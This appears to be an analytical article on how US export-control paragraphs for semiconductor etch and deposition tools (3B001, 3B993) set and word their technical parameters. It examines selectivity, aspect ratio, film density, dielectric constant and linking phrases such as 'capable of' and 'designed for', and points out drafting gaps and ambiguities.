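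"Largest" is more useful for dealing with recipes. It most naturally means the highest selectivity that the tool reaches with any recipe, so an exporter cannot avoid the control by quoting a figure from a deliberately poor one. Nobody can try every recipe, though, so the maker knows only the best result so far, and a customer's engineers may improve on it after delivery. If the maker sends them a better recipe, a separate eCFR entry, 3E905, may apply. It controls technology for producing gate-all-around circuits and expressly includes process recipes, which it defines as "a set of conditions and parameters for a particular process step", but it excludes technology for tool qualification and maintenance.

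Even with the recipe fixed, high selectivity is difficult to measure because the etch removes so little silicon. In the 30 nm example, the 0.3 nm lost is about two layers of atoms. An error of 0.1 nm either way would put the measured selectivity anywhere from 75:1 to 150:1. Etching 300 nm of a thick test film would remove 3 nm of silicon, and the same error would then give a range of only 97:1 to 103:1. However, a plain film may etch differently from thin layers buried in a stack, and the note doesn't specify which to use.

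Etch rates also vary between runs. TU Delft's *Dry Etch Recipe for SiGe alloy in Chlorine based RIE* gives a reproducibility of 10 per cent for a recipe in a university laboratory. It also notes that the rate is almost proportional to radio-frequency power and depends considerably on loading, the amount of material the plasma has to etch. That recipe is anisotropic, and a production tool should be steadier. But if the etch rates of both materials could vary by 10 per cent in either direction, the measured selectivity of a tool with a true selectivity of 100:1 might be anywhere from 82:1 to 122:1. A better technical note would specify the test film, the amount to remove and the number of runs to average.

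### Deep holes in insulating material

Aspect ratio matters most in memory. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor, which the fab builds in a deep hole in an insulating layer. In its December 2024 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that as memory cells shrink, the diameter of the capacitor has to shrink too. The charge it can hold depends on its surface area, which for a tall, narrow cylinder is roughly

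area = π × width × depth

If a hole's width halves, its depth has to double to keep the same area, so the aspect ratio quadruples. Better insulating films can reduce the extra depth needed, but the holes still tend to become narrower and deeper.

Paragraph 3B993.c.1 combines an aspect ratio above 30:1 and an opening under 100 nm with two hardware conditions, pulsed radio-frequency power and a gas valve faster than 300 milliseconds. In deep holes, the pauses between power pulses give waste gas time to leave and fresh gas time to reach the bottom, and let some of the electric charge on the walls drain away. Fast valves let the tool alternate quickly between a gas that etches and one that protects the walls. BIS connects these features with atomic layer etching, which removes material in very thin, controlled steps.

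BIS wrote the neighbouring paragraph, 3B993.c.2, for DRAM. It keeps the 30:1 ratio but drops both hardware conditions, and requires an opening under 40 nm. It applies only to tools that c.1 does not cover, and excludes tools designed for wafers smaller than 300 mm.

According to BIS, capacitors have to be as narrow as the 40 nm limit in c.2 to fit into a single advanced DRAM cell. The definition of an advanced-node chip supports this. When BIS wrote c.2, the definition's limit for a DRAM cell was 0.0019 square micrometres, or 1,900 square nanometres; BIS has since raised it to 0.0026. A round hole 40 nm wide takes up about 1,260 square nanometres, roughly two-thirds of a cell at the original limit, and leaves the rest for the walls between holes. A hole 80 nm wide would take up about 5,030, more than two and a half times the cell's area. The 40 nm limit therefore follows the definition fairly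 well, whereas the 100 nm limit in c.1 must be aimed at other structures too.

The table shows how several holes compare with the two paragraphs, leaving aside the hardware conditions in c.1.

| Width at top | Depth | Aspect ratio | Fits c.1? | Fits c.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 nm | 2.4 micrometres | 30:1 | No | No |
| 80 nm | 2.5 micrometres | 31.25:1 | Yes | No |
| 35 nm | 1.2 micrometres | 34:1 | Yes | Yes |
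| 120 nm | 6 micrometres | 50:1 | No | No |

The hole 80 nm wide and 2.4 micrometres deep has an aspect ratio of exactly 30:1, so it meets neither paragraph, because both require a ratio "greater than" 30:1. One more nanometre of depth would be enough for c.1. The hole in the last row has a much higher aspect ratio but is too wide. Neither result determines the machine's classification, because the paragraphs describe what equipment enables. A tool that etches the first hole may well be able to go 100 nm deeper, and one that etches the last could probably make a narrower hole with a ratio of more than 30:1.

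The answer also depends on where the exporter measures. Both paragraphs limit the width at the top surface, but neither specifies which width to use for the aspect ratio. Deep holes usually taper, and if the 80 nm hole narrows to 60 nm at the bottom, its ratio is 30:1 by the top width and 40:1 by the bottom width. The depth is also uncertain, because ions and gas must pass through the mask on top of the insulator during etching. If 600 nm of mask remains, the path is 3 micrometres long and the ratio is 37.5:1, but it returns to 30:1 once the fab strips the mask. A technical note could settle both points by defining aspect ratio as the depth etched into the insulator divided by the width at the top.

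Besides DRAM tools, c.1 is likely to catch etchers for NAND flash memory, whose makers etch holes through a tall stack of insulating films. As a rough illustration, if the opening is 90 nm wide and each memory layer adds 50 nm of height, a 64-layer chip needs a hole 3.2 micrometres deep, with a depth-to-width ratio of about 36:1. A 128-layer chip needs a ratio of about 71:1. Since NAND counts as advanced only from 128 layers, a threshold of 30:1 looks far too low.

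But a fab can also build a 128-layer chip in two halves. It etches the first 64 layers, fills the holes temporarily, adds another 64 layers on top and etches again, so neither etch has to exceed about 36:1. Aligning the two sets of holes is difficult and the extra steps cost money, but the method lets less capable etchers make advanced chips. Raising the threshold to 70:1 would exempt more mature production but would fail to catch this method. Even the present threshold leaves some room for the method. A tool that could etch an 80 nm wide hole no deeper than 2.4 micrometres could make a hole twice as deep in two stages, with a combined ratio of 60:1.

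The hardware conditions leave another gap. A tool whose valves are too slow for c.1 is covered by c.2 only if it can make openings under 40 nm. Such a tool suited to openings between 40 and 100 nm could therefore fall outside both, although 3B993.c.3, a neighbouring paragraph based on hardware, might still cover it.

### Etching for stacked chips

Both aspect-ratio paragraphs cover only insulating materials, so they exclude the deep silicon etchers used to make power transistors and motion sensors. That limit would also exclude the tools that etch through-silicon vias, which connect the stacked DRAM dies in high-bandwidth memory, so in December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added paragraphs on two steps in making these vias, etching the hole and later exposing its far end.

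Paragraph 3B001.c.4 covers equipment designed to etch the hole. The tool must meet all three of these conditions:

- It etches silicon at more than 7 micrometres a minute.
- The depth of its holes varies across the wafer by no more than 2 per cent.
- The via has an aspect ratio of 10:1 or more.

BIS believes the 10:1 ratio describes the vias in advanced packaging and not those in older processes. The other two conditions identify volume production, because a fab needs speed for throughput and evenness for a good yield of working chips.

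For example, a via 5 micrometres wide and 50 micrometres deep has an aspect ratio of exactly 10:1, which is enough here because the paragraph uses "greater than or equal to", unlike the paragraphs on insulating materials. A production tool that etches at 7 micrometres a minute takes about 7 minutes and 9 seconds to make it, while a laboratory tool that etches at 2 micrometres a minute takes 25 minutes. The laboratory tool may make an equally good via, but a fab would need three or four laboratory tools to match the output of one production tool.

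Speed is therefore a reasonable sign of volume production, but a weak one near the threshold. A tool that etches at 6.9 micrometres a minute falls outside the paragraph and takes only about six seconds longer to etch the same via. A maker could slow its machine by that much without the customer noticing. Speed limits work better when they fall in a wide gap between the speeds of laboratory and production tools, and BIS did not publish any figures on those speeds.

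Paragraph c.4 should have a technical note explaining how to measure all of its numbers, but it has none. Silicon usually etches more slowly as a hole gets deeper, and the rate also depends on how much of the wafer is exposed to the plasma. A tool might etch a shallow trench at 10 micrometres a minute and a 10:1 via at 5. This tool would meet the speed and aspect-ratio conditions in separate runs but never in the same one, and the paragraph does not require it to meet them together.

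Exporters can also calculate non-uniformity in several ways. Suppose the via depths on a wafer range from 49 to 51 micrometres, with an average of 50. An exporter who divides half the range by the average gets 2 per cent, and the tool meets the condition. Dividing the full range by the average gives 4 per cent, so the paragraph does not cover the same tool. BIS added to the confusion by writing "less than 2%" in its explanation and "less than or equal 2 percent" in the control text, which takes precedence.

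After etching the vias and filling them with metal, the manufacturer turns the wafer over and grinds away most of the silicon from the back, stopping just short of the vias. A "reveal etch" then removes the last few micrometres to expose their ends. Grinding leaves the wafer slightly uneven. If 5 micrometres of silicon covers the vias at the centre and 7 micrometres at the edge, an even etch that uncovers the edge vias will leave the central ones sticking out 2 micrometres too far. A tool that etches the edge 40 per cent faster than the centre uncovers them all at the same time.

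Paragraph 3B001.c.3 describes the equipment for doing this and contains no performance figures. The tool must have at least two independent radio-frequency sources, at least two independent gas sources, a way to compensate for the uneven thickness, and a detector that shows when the vias appear. An exporter can check most of this from the design, and a maker can't avoid the control by slightly lowering a performance figure. But the paragraph doesn't define "independent", so it is unclear whether one generator or gas supply feeding two separately adjustable zones counts as one source or two.

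The scope of paragraph c.3 is doubtful in other ways too. It covers only anisotropic dry etching, although etch direction matters little when a tool removes a layer from a whole surface, and some manufacturers reveal vias with wet chemicals instead. It also has no aspect-ratio condition, so it may cover tools that reveal the older kinds of via that BIS tried to exclude from c.4.

### When to use results and when to use hardware

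A result parameter works well when few mature processes need the result. Selectivity between silicon germanium and silicon is the best example among etch tools, because the main reason to etch silicon germanium 100 times as fast as silicon is to build the newest transistors. A result parameter also still applies if a maker reaches the same result another way. BIS followed this reasoning in December 2024 when it removed a condition about the chamber's atmosphere from 3B001.a.4, which covers tools that grow crystalline silicon layers, so that the paragraph would cover systems with similar performance "regardless of their architecture or configuration".

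Result parameters are also less of a burden on manufacturers than they may seem, because etch-tool makers normally process sample wafers for customers before a sale and so already have much of the data. But a used-equipment dealer may have only the machine and its parts list, and can check a valve or a generator much more easily than an aspect ratio.

Hardware parameters suit the reveal etch, where the result depends on how unevenly someone else ground the wafer. They can also narrow a result that would cover too many tools by itself. This may explain why the two paragraphs on insulating materials differ. An opening under 40 nm is specific enough to advanced DRAM to need no further condition, but an opening under 100 nm is not, so BIS added requirements for pulsed power and a fast valve. As a result, the 100 nm paragraph does not cover tools with slower valves.

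A drafter could reduce that gap by adding an alternative to c.1 that covers any tool able to exceed, for example, an aspect ratio of 50:1 at openings under 100 nm, whatever its hardware. On the rough NAND figures above, this would cover an etcher with slow valves that can make a 128-layer chip in one pass. It would not cover an etcher that can make only 64 layers at a time, even though a fab could make the same chip by using that machine twice.

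## Writing parameters for deposition tools

In the eCFR as of 12 August 2026, entries 3B001 and 3B993 had twenty-two paragraphs on deposition tools and eight on etch tools. BIS could often specify a ratio or the shape of a hole for etch tools, but for deposition tools it usually has to name the material as well, because the same method may produce a routine film in one machine and an advanced film in another.

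The material's function also matters. A fab may use cobalt as a liner, which helps another metal stick to the walls of a hole, as a cap on a copper wire, or as the fill, the metal that carries the current. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that contacts and the lowest wires had become a bottleneck for transistor performance. One reason is the barrier, a thin film that keeps the metal from spreading into the surrounding insulator but conducts poorly. In a round hole 100 nm wide, a barrier 2 nm thick leaves 92 per cent of the cross-section for the metal. In a hole 15 nm wide, the same barrier leaves only 54 per cent, which nearly doubles the resistance. Several control paragraphs therefore cover tools that let a fab omit the barrier or fill the hole with a different metal.

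### Naming the film and the method

The shortest paragraph, 3B001.d.1, covers equipment designed for cobalt electroplating or electroless plating. In electroplating, an electric current deposits metal from a solution onto the wafer. In electroless plating, a chemical in the solution supplies the electrons, so the tool needs no current. *Annex A ECCN categories*, a copy of the list from the technology distributor Westcon-Comstor, has the October 2022 wording, which covered only equipment for depositing cobalt "through electroplating processes" and so excluded electroless tools.

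The commenter who persuaded BIS to add electroless plating in 2023 said the original paragraph was too narrow. Electroless plating was another way to carry out a selective cobalt process that BIS already controlled elsewhere in the entry, and the commenter considered the equipment specific to chips at 14 nm or smaller. Merkx and Mackus confirm that both electroless plating and CVD can grow cobalt selectively. They consider CVD easier to control and its films generally better, with fewer voids, so the omission may have mattered less than it seems.

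BIS left out the comment's reference to "an alloy of cobalt", so the paragraph mentions only cobalt. According to Merkx and Mackus, researchers have found that alloys of cobalt, tungsten and phosphorus make copper wires even more reliable than pure cobalt does. A tool designed for such an alloy does deposit cobalt, and BIS probably meant to cover it. Writing "cobalt or cobalt alloys" would have made that clear.

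A control that names one deposition method may not cover other methods that produce the same film. In 2023 BIS removed cobalt from the paragraph on filling features by ALD, now 3B001.d.7, saying that its changes to d.2 dealt with cobalt. But d.2 covers cobalt fill only by CVD. Many engineers regard ALD as a kind of CVD, but BIS lists the two separately in d.10. If they are separate methods, a tool designed to fill holes with cobalt by ALD may be outside both paragraphs.

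Paragraph 3B001.d.12 also specifies where the metal grows, covering equipment designed to deposit a metal layer by selective growth of tungsten or molybdenum without a barrier. Selective growth and the absence of a barrier are linked because, as Merkx and Mackus explain, an ordinary barrier covers both the walls of the hole and the bare metal at the bottom, so nothing favors growth from the bottom. A fab can avoid this by leaving out the barrier or by depositing it selectively, on the walls alone. Paragraph d.6 covers ALD tools for selective barriers and liners, and a note includes those that leave the fill metal in direct contact with the conductor below.

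None of these paragraphs defines "selective". For etching, BIS set a ratio of 100:1 and specified a test film. Selectivity in deposition is harder to reduce to one ratio because it declines as the film grows. Merkx and Mackus report that most of the best processes begin to lose selectivity after several nanometres. Polishing also leaves 1,000 to 10,000 metal atoms on each square micrometre of insulator, and unwanted metal can grow on them even if the chemistry is perfect. Some cobalt processes grew several nanometres on metal with no visible deposit on plain silicon dioxide, but similar processes lost selectivity above 3 nm on real wiring.

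A manufacturer could call the same tool selective or non-selective, depending on the test wafer. That label can determine the tool's classification under d.4.b, which covers a selective cobalt process and has a note excluding non-selective equipment. A technical note could require, for example, that the tool deposit 5 nm on the metal lines of a patterned, polished wafer before the average thickness on the insulator reaches 0.1 nm.

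Paragraph 3B001.d.13, on depositing ruthenium from an organometallic compound, specifies both the film and the precursor. A sputtering tool is outside it, and so is a tool designed for an inorganic precursor such as ruthenium tetroxide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), the December 2024 rule, partly closed this gap with paragraph d.18. That paragraph covers ALD of ruthenium, molybdenum or a combination of them, from any type of precursor, if the tool meets two conditions:

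- Its metal source can operate above 75 °C.
- Its chamber uses a reducing agent containing hydrogen at a pressure of at least 30 torr, about 4 per cent of atmospheric pressure.

The temperature condition suits molybdenum, which often comes as a solid that needs heating. Ruthenium tetroxide evaporates readily near room temperature, so a tool designed only for that chemical could still fall outside both paragraphs. Some fabs keep toxic precursors in a separate area, the sub-fab, and pipe them to the tool. BIS explains in a note that the precursor source need not be part of the machine, so an exporter cannot avoid d.18 by shipping the machine without the source.

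BIS uses "organometallic" in six of the 3B001.d paragraphs and subparagraphs on metal films, but the word's meaning there is uncertain. Chemists often reserve it for compounds in which the metal bonds directly to carbon. A common precursor for titanium nitride, tetrakis(dimethylamido)titanium, contains carbon, but its titanium bonds to nitrogen. Under the strict definition, a tool designed for this precursor would not meet the titanium nitride condition in d.4.c. BIS states the strict definition in 3C003, an entry on chemicals, but gives no definition in 3B001. BIS could cover both kinds of compound by writing "metal-organic precursor, whether or not the metal bonds directly to carbon".

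### Temperature ranges and sequences of steps

When no single step is distinctive, BIS describes a sequence. Paragraph 3B001.d.4.c covers multi-chamber or multi-station equipment designed to make a metal contact by performing all of these processes:

- depositing titanium nitride or tungsten carbide from an organometallic compound, with the wafer between 20 and 500 °C
- sputtering cobalt at a pressure between 133.3 millipascals and 13.33 pascals, with the wafer below 500 °C
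- depositing cobalt from an organometallic compound at a pressure between 133.3 pascals and 13.33 kilopascals, with the wafer between 20 and 500 °C

The first film is presumably the barrier. The sputtered cobalt gives the last layer a surface to grow on. Fabs use titanium nitride and sputtering for many other purposes, so a control on either step alone would affect far more than advanced chips, but few mature processes are likely to need the whole sequence.

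The 2023 versions of d.4.a and d.4.b referred to tools "performing the following processes", which left some doubt about whether a tool had to perform every step. BIS later inserted "all of" to make clear that it did, so a platform missing one step is not covered by the paragraph. For example, d.4.a requires a hydrogen plasma treatment, a treatment with oxygen or ozone plasma, and tungsten deposition. A fab that can carry out the oxygen treatment in another machine can buy a platform that performs only the other two steps. In December 2024, BIS widened the paragraph by dropping the requirement for vacuum or inert gas between steps.

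The odd pressure figures are round numbers in torr, the unit that many process engineers use. The range is 1 to 100 millitorr for sputtering and 1 to 100 torr for the organometallic step. Sputtering usually takes place at a few millitorr because denser gas would scatter the metal atoms on their way to the wafer. CVD usually needs higher pressures. The ranges therefore describe how the two methods normally work, and probably exclude few tools beyond those already excluded by the names of the methods.

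The temperature ranges look even less useful. Paragraph d.3 covers single-chamber tools that deposit tungsten from an organometallic compound between 100 and 500 °C and treat the surface with a hydrogen-based plasma. The tungsten step in d.4.a has the same range. Ordinary tungsten CVD, which mature fabs have used for decades, typically runs at about 300 to 450 °C, so the range does not separate old processes from new ones. The upper limit also excludes few useful processes, because high temperatures damage the materials already on the wafer. Fabs generally keep a wafer below about 400 °C once it has copper wiring. The lower limit of 20 °C in other paragraphs is roughly cleanroom temperature, so it excludes only processes that cool the wafer.

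The organometallic tungsten precursor and the plasma treatment together distinguish the tools in d.3. BIS has published no evidence that the temperature range excludes a mature-node tool. Even if the range excludes nothing today, it may help a manufacturer avoid the control later. If plasma assistance allowed the tungsten step to run at 95 °C, a tool designed for that temperature would fall outside d.3 even though it made the same contact. It is better to leave out a limit unless the drafter can name a process it is meant to exclude.

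Paragraph d.8, on ALD of "work function metal", has a similar weakness. The work function is the energy needed to remove an electron from a metal, and in a transistor's gate it helps set the voltage at which the transistor switches. The tool must meet all of these conditions:

- It has more than one metal source, one of them for an aluminium precursor.
- It has a precursor vessel that can operate above 30 °C.
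- It deposits titanium aluminium carbide with a work function above 4.0 electronvolts.

Pure titanium has a work function of about 4.3 eV, and most other gate metals also exceed 4.0 eV. So the named compound and the aluminium source narrow the control paragraph far more than the 4.0 eV threshold does.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted 3B001.d.11 in December 2024 because it missed the intended equipment. This was a more basic mistake than its wide ranges. The paragraph required equipment to deposit a layer of tungsten nitride and then a layer of tungsten, by CVD or a cyclic process. Both steps could run at 20 to 500 °C, and the tungsten step could run at 1 to 400 torr. BIS said that d.7, d.8 and d.10 already covered the equipment it had in mind.

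BIS did not say which condition was wrong. It was most likely the tungsten nitride layer, because none of the three other paragraphs mentions it. If the intended tools made good tungsten without that layer, d.11 did not cover them, while an older tool that used the layer could easily have met the temperature and pressure conditions. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because d.8 concerns titanium aluminium carbide, not tungsten.

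With so many similar paragraphs, BIS has also made clerical mistakes. In 2023 it told a commenter that it had moved the old control on work function metals to d.12, but the control is in d.8, as BIS stated later in the same rule. The 2023 version of d.4.d also gave the upper pressure limit for depositing copper by PVD as 13.33 kilopascals, a thousand times the present limit of 13.33 pascals. BIS may have fixed this in April 2024, through the technical corrections in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), or in the December rule. The pressure error probably changed no tool's classification, since copper sputtering normally takes place far below either limit.

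### Properties of the finished film

Paragraph 3B001.d.10 covers ALD or CVD of low-fluorine tungsten. Fabs usually deposit tungsten films from tungsten hexafluoride, and some of the fluorine stays in the film, where it can raise the resistance or attack neighbouring materials. The limit is 10¹⁹ fluorine atoms per cubic centimetre. Solid tungsten contains about 6.3 × 10²² atoms in the same volume, so the film must have less than one fluorine atom for every 6,300 tungsten atoms.

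The paragraph sets a precise fluorine limit, but its wording is otherwise imprecise. It refers to deposition "of plasma enhanced of low fluorine tungsten (FW)" films. Plasma can enhance a process but not a film, so BIS may have meant to cover only plasma-enhanced deposition. If so, the paragraph does not cover a tool that makes equally pure tungsten using heat alone. BIS also does not specify whether the limit applies to the average or the highest concentration. The two may differ considerably, because fluorine can collect where the tungsten meets another layer.

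The paragraph on carbon hard masks, 3B001.d.5, has changed more than most. A hard mask is a tough layer that holds the pattern during a long etch, when ions would wear away the light-sensitive resist. In 2023 BIS controlled equipment designed for plasma-enhanced CVD of carbon hard masks more than 100 nm thick and with stress below 450 MPa. BIS said smaller features required masks with better etch selectivity and greater transparency, but neither thickness nor stress measures those properties.

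Stress does matter, because a stressed film can bend the wafer or distort narrow lines. But the film's pull on the wafer is roughly

force per unit width = stress × thickness

At 450 megapascals, a film 2 micrometres thick pulls twenty times as hard as one 100 nanometres thick, so a single stress limit means little for films of such different thicknesses. Engineers often record compressive stress as a negative number, so a film at minus 800 megapascals is numerically below 450 even though its stress is much greater in magnitude. BIS did not say which sign convention to use.

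In December 2024 BIS replaced both conditions. The mask must now be more than 2 micrometres thick and have a density above 1.7 grams per cubic centimetre. BIS did not explain the change to d.5, but in describing the new paragraph 3B993.d.3 it said that denser masks give better etch selectivity and reproduce patterns more faithfully. Density is therefore closer to what BIS wanted to control. It is also fairly easy to check by weighing a wafer before and after deposition. On a 300 mm wafer, a film 2 micrometres thick weighs about 240 milligrams at a density of 1.7 and 226 milligrams at 1.6.

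Paragraph 3B993.d.3 covers equipment designed to deposit a carbon layer of any thickness, with a density above 1.6, by any kind of CVD. Suppose a plasma-enhanced CVD tool is designed for films 1.5 micrometres thick with a density of 1.75. The tool falls outside 3B001.d.5 because the film, though dense enough, is too thin. It falls under 3B993.d.3 instead, so it is not subject to the country-wide licence requirement for China that applies to 3B001.d tools. The table compares it with four other tools.

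| Method | Film thickness | Density (g/cm³) | Meets 3B001.d.5? | Meets 3B993.d.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma-enhanced CVD | 1.5 micrometres | 1.75 | No | Yes |
| Plasma-enhanced CVD | 2.5 micrometres | 1.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Plasma-enhanced CVD | 2.5 micrometres | 1.65 | No | Yes |
| CVD using heat alone | 2.5 micrometres | 1.75 | No | Yes |
| Plasma-enhanced CVD | 2.5 micrometres | 1.55 | No | No |

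The thickness limit is the weakest part of d.5. If the film in the first row grows at a steady rate, running the tool only a third longer will make the film thicker than 2 micrometres. Stress often limits thickness, because a highly stressed film may crack or peel as it grows, and BIS has removed the condition on stress.

The tool in the second row matches both paragraphs. BIS avoided this overlap in 3B993.d.1 and d.4 by excluding tools that the corresponding 3B001 paragraphs cover, but left that exclusion out of d.3. An exporter should presumably follow the stricter entry, since otherwise 3B001.d.5 would have no effect.

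BIS also described 3B993.d.3 as a control on hard masks, but the text covers any "carbon material layer" that meets a density condition. Diamond, at about 3.5 g/cm³ compared with about 2.2 for graphite, would meet it. The control could therefore cover a reactor designed to grow diamond on semiconductor wafers to carry heat away from the circuits, though it has nothing to do with hard masks. Using the words "hard mask" in 3B993.d.3, as 3B001.d.5 does, would exclude that reactor.

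### Insulators and the shapes they must coat

For insulators, BIS combines the film's dielectric constant, k, with the geometry of the surface underneath. The dielectric constant measures how much an insulator increases the charge that two conductors can store at a given voltage. Silicon dioxide has a k of about 3.9. Designers want a low k between wires, where stored charge slows signals and wastes power, and a high k in memory capacitors, where stored charge represents the data.

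In December 2024, BIS split the old 3B001.d.14 into two paragraphs and changed three of its four numbers. Both paragraphs cover depositing a film containing silicon and carbon, using radicals that the tool generates away from the wafer.

| Condition | 3B001.d.14 | 3B993.d.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dielectric constant | Below 4.4 | Below 5.3 |
| Aspect ratio of the feature | Above 5:1 | Above 5:1 |
| Width of the opening | Below 35 nm | Below 70 nm |
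| Distance from one feature to the next | Below 45 nm | Below 100 nm |

A tool must meet all four conditions to fall under the stricter entry. A tool that deposits a film with a k of 4.2 and can coat openings 30 nm wide, but only where the features are at least 50 nm apart from centre to centre, belongs in 3B993. BIS also corrected the grammar of the 2023 version, which listed the aspect ratio as a property of the deposited film. The new text makes clear that the ratio describes the feature.

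Ordinary silicon dioxide would meet either limit on k, so only the carbon requirement excludes it. But BIS did not set a minimum amount of carbon. Silicon dioxide made from carbon-containing precursors can retain traces of carbon, and someone could argue that such a film "contains" carbon. A minimum percentage would prevent that argument.

BIS moved all of the related control on furnaces that coat many wafers at once to 3B993.d.2, with the older limits of 5.3, 70 nm and 100 nm. A furnace that produces a film with a k of 4.2 in openings 30 nm wide and 40 nm apart is in 3B993, while a radical-assisted tool that produces the same film is in 3B001. BIS gave no reason for treating them differently.

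The furnace paragraph specifies hardware and chemistry in detail. The furnace must have a rack for vertically stacked wafers and at least two vertical gas injectors, and must keep the wafers between 400 and 650 °C. It must also supply the silicon source and propene, a hydrocarbon gas, through a different injector from the nitrogen or oxygen source. This temperature range is more useful than the ones for metals because it excludes cooler, plasma-based processes. Naming propene is a weakness, however, because if another hydrocarbon can supply the carbon, a furnace designed for that gas is outside the paragraph even if its hardware and film are the same.

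Two paragraphs cover the insulator between closely spaced wires. Paragraph 3B001.d.15 covers tools for void-free, plasma-enhanced deposition of a film with a k below 3.3 in gaps of less than 25 nm between metal lines. BIS intended it for films that have a low k as soon as they are deposited. Many advanced films reach a low enough k only after exposure to ultraviolet light, so in December 2024 BIS added d.17 for tools that deposit and cure the film on one platform. Combining the two steps protects the uncured film from moisture in the air. A fab willing to accept some exposure to moisture could instead buy separate deposition and curing machines, which d.17 would not cover.

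Paragraph d.17 also has a confusing aspect ratio. The film must be between 6 and 20 nm thick, with a k below 3.0, on metal features less than 24 nm apart that have an aspect ratio "equal to or greater than 1:1.8". BIS normally puts depth first, as it spells out in 3B993.d.2. On that convention, a gap 12 nm wide needs to be only 6.7 nm deep. If BIS meant to put width first, the gap must be at least 21.6 nm deep, which seems more likely for an advanced chip. But a harder gap of the same width, 30 nm deep, would then fail the test because its ratio, 1:2.5, is numerically smaller than 1:1.8. If BIS did mean width first, "depth at least 1.8 times the width" would have been unambiguous.

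For DRAM capacitors, the stored charge at a given voltage is proportional to

k × area ÷ thickness of the insulator

With a higher k, the capacitor can be shallower. The stricter paragraph, 3B001.d.19, covers tools that deposit a conformal film (one of even thickness) with a k above 40 in features with an aspect ratio above 200:1. Paragraph 3B993.d.4 lowers these limits to 35 and 50:1. In a hole 40 nm wide, the two ratios correspond to depths of 8 and 2 micrometres. The difference in k matters less, because raising it from 35 to 40 adds only 14 per cent to the stored charge if the area and thickness stay the same.

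The Bureau of Industry and Security associates an aspect ratio of 50:1 with advanced DRAM and 200:1 with three-dimensional DRAM, which stacks memory cells vertically. A tool needs both the higher k and the higher aspect ratio to fall under 3B001. If it can coat a 250:1 hole but only with a film whose k is 38, it falls under 3B993. If the film's k is 30, neither paragraph covers the tool at any aspect ratio.

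Both paragraphs also require direct liquid injection, in which the tool feeds in the precursor as a liquid and vaporises it. When a precursor evaporates poorly, this helps the tool supply enough vapour to coat the large surface of a deep hole. BIS explained that both controls concern materials that require "two metal precursors", but the paragraphs require injection of "more than two metal precursors".

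The difference could exclude the tools that BIS described. Strontium titanate, a high-k material studied for DRAM capacitors, contains two metals. A tool designed to inject one strontium precursor and one titanium precursor injects exactly two, so it falls outside both paragraphs even if it can coat a 300:1 hole. A third injection line might bring the tool into scope, but only if "injection of more than two" refers to what the machine can inject rather than what the film needs.

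Because "more than two" appears in both paragraphs, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have intended it and made the mistake in its explanation. BIS seems more likely to have meant "two or more", since it described the requirement as two precursors in both cases. BIS extended the comment period on the rule to 14 March 2025, which gave exporters time to raise the problem. On 12 August 2026, the eCFR still had "more than two" in both paragraphs.

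## Choosing between “capable of” and “designed for”

The phrase that connects a machine to a parameter can change which machines a paragraph covers, even when the number stays the same. Suppose a company designs an etcher for holes with an aspect ratio of up to 20:1, and a customer's engineers later write a recipe that reaches 35:1. A paragraph with a 30:1 limit would cover this etcher if the wording is "capable of" exceeding that ratio, but not if it is "designed for" exceeding it.

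### How the linking words differ

The clearest official comparison comes from missile controls. The Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), a control list that a group of governments maintains jointly, explains three phrases:

- Equipment is "capable of" a task if it is suitable for it, even if nobody configured it for that purpose. For example, any memory circuit built to military specifications is capable of operating in a missile's guidance system.
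- Equipment is "designed or modified" for a task if development or later modification gave it properties that make it fit for the task. It may have other uses. A titanium-coated pump designed for a missile can also pump corrosive liquids.
- Equipment is "specially designed" for a task only if it has no other function or use.

These explanations do not govern American controls on chip tools, and BIS defines "specially designed" differently. BIS's 2023 notes to 3B001 define "radical" but not "designed for" or "enabling", so exporters must rely on the ordinary meaning of those words. The table applies several wordings to the etcher that its maker designed for 20:1.

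| Wording | Does it cover the etcher? |
|---|---|
| Capable of etching holes above 30:1 | Yes |
| Designed for etching holes above 30:1 | Probably not |
| Designed or modified for etching holes above 30:1 | Probably not, unless someone rebuilds it for deeper holes |
| Designed for etching, and enabling holes above 30:1 | Probably |
| Specified to etch holes above 30:1 | Not if the data sheet stops at 20:1 |

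The fourth wording is close to the one BIS uses for high-aspect-ratio etchers in 3B993.c.1. The maker must have designed or modified the tool for anisotropic etching of insulators, but the aspect ratio comes after "enabling", so it describes what the tool makes possible. The selectivity paragraph, 3B001.c.1.a, similarly requires design for isotropic dry etching, then adds "having a largest" selectivity of at least 100:1. The 2023 control on carbon hard masks instead put the thickness and stress in the description of what the maker designed the tool to deposit. A drafter therefore has to check which words the number modifies, as well as which verb opens the paragraph.

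"Enabling" matters less in a heading. According to *Classification Details*, an online copy of control list entries, 3B994 covers equipment that "enables" advanced-node production, "as follows". The items listed below the heading determine what the entry covers.

BIS uses "by performing" to narrow a design purpose to a particular method. Paragraph 3B001.d.3, for example, covers equipment designed to fabricate a metal contact by performing a tungsten deposition and a plasma treatment in one chamber. It does not cover a tool designed to make the same contact another way.

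Elsewhere on the list, a paragraph on ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into the wafer, covers machines "designed and optimized" to operate at a given energy and current. An exporter could argue that a machine that merely reaches those values is not covered. In the eCFR, a paragraph on electronic instruments covers those "specified to perform" certain conversions between analogue and digital signals. An exporter can check that wording against a data sheet, but a cautious manufacturer may publish figures well below what its product can do.

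### The defined term “specially designed”

"Specially designed" has a long definition in part 772 of the American regulations. As the Bureau of Industry and Security defines it, an item is specially designed if it meets either of two tests:

- As a result of development, it has properties "peculiarly responsible" for achieving or exceeding the performance, characteristics or functions in the relevant paragraph.
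- It is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with an item on the Commerce Control List or the separate US Munitions List.

The second test is very broad, so BIS provides six exclusions. They apply only to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software, and release an item if any of these is true:

1. An official determination has already placed it outside the list, or in a paragraph that does not use "specially designed".
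2. It is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder.
3. It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as a part used in a product that is already in production and is either unlisted or subject only to anti-terrorism controls.
4. Its developer knew that it would be for use both in listed products and in products that are unlisted or subject only to anti-terrorism controls.
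5. Its developer made it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.
6. Its developer intended it for unlisted products, alone or together with products subject only to anti-terrorism controls.

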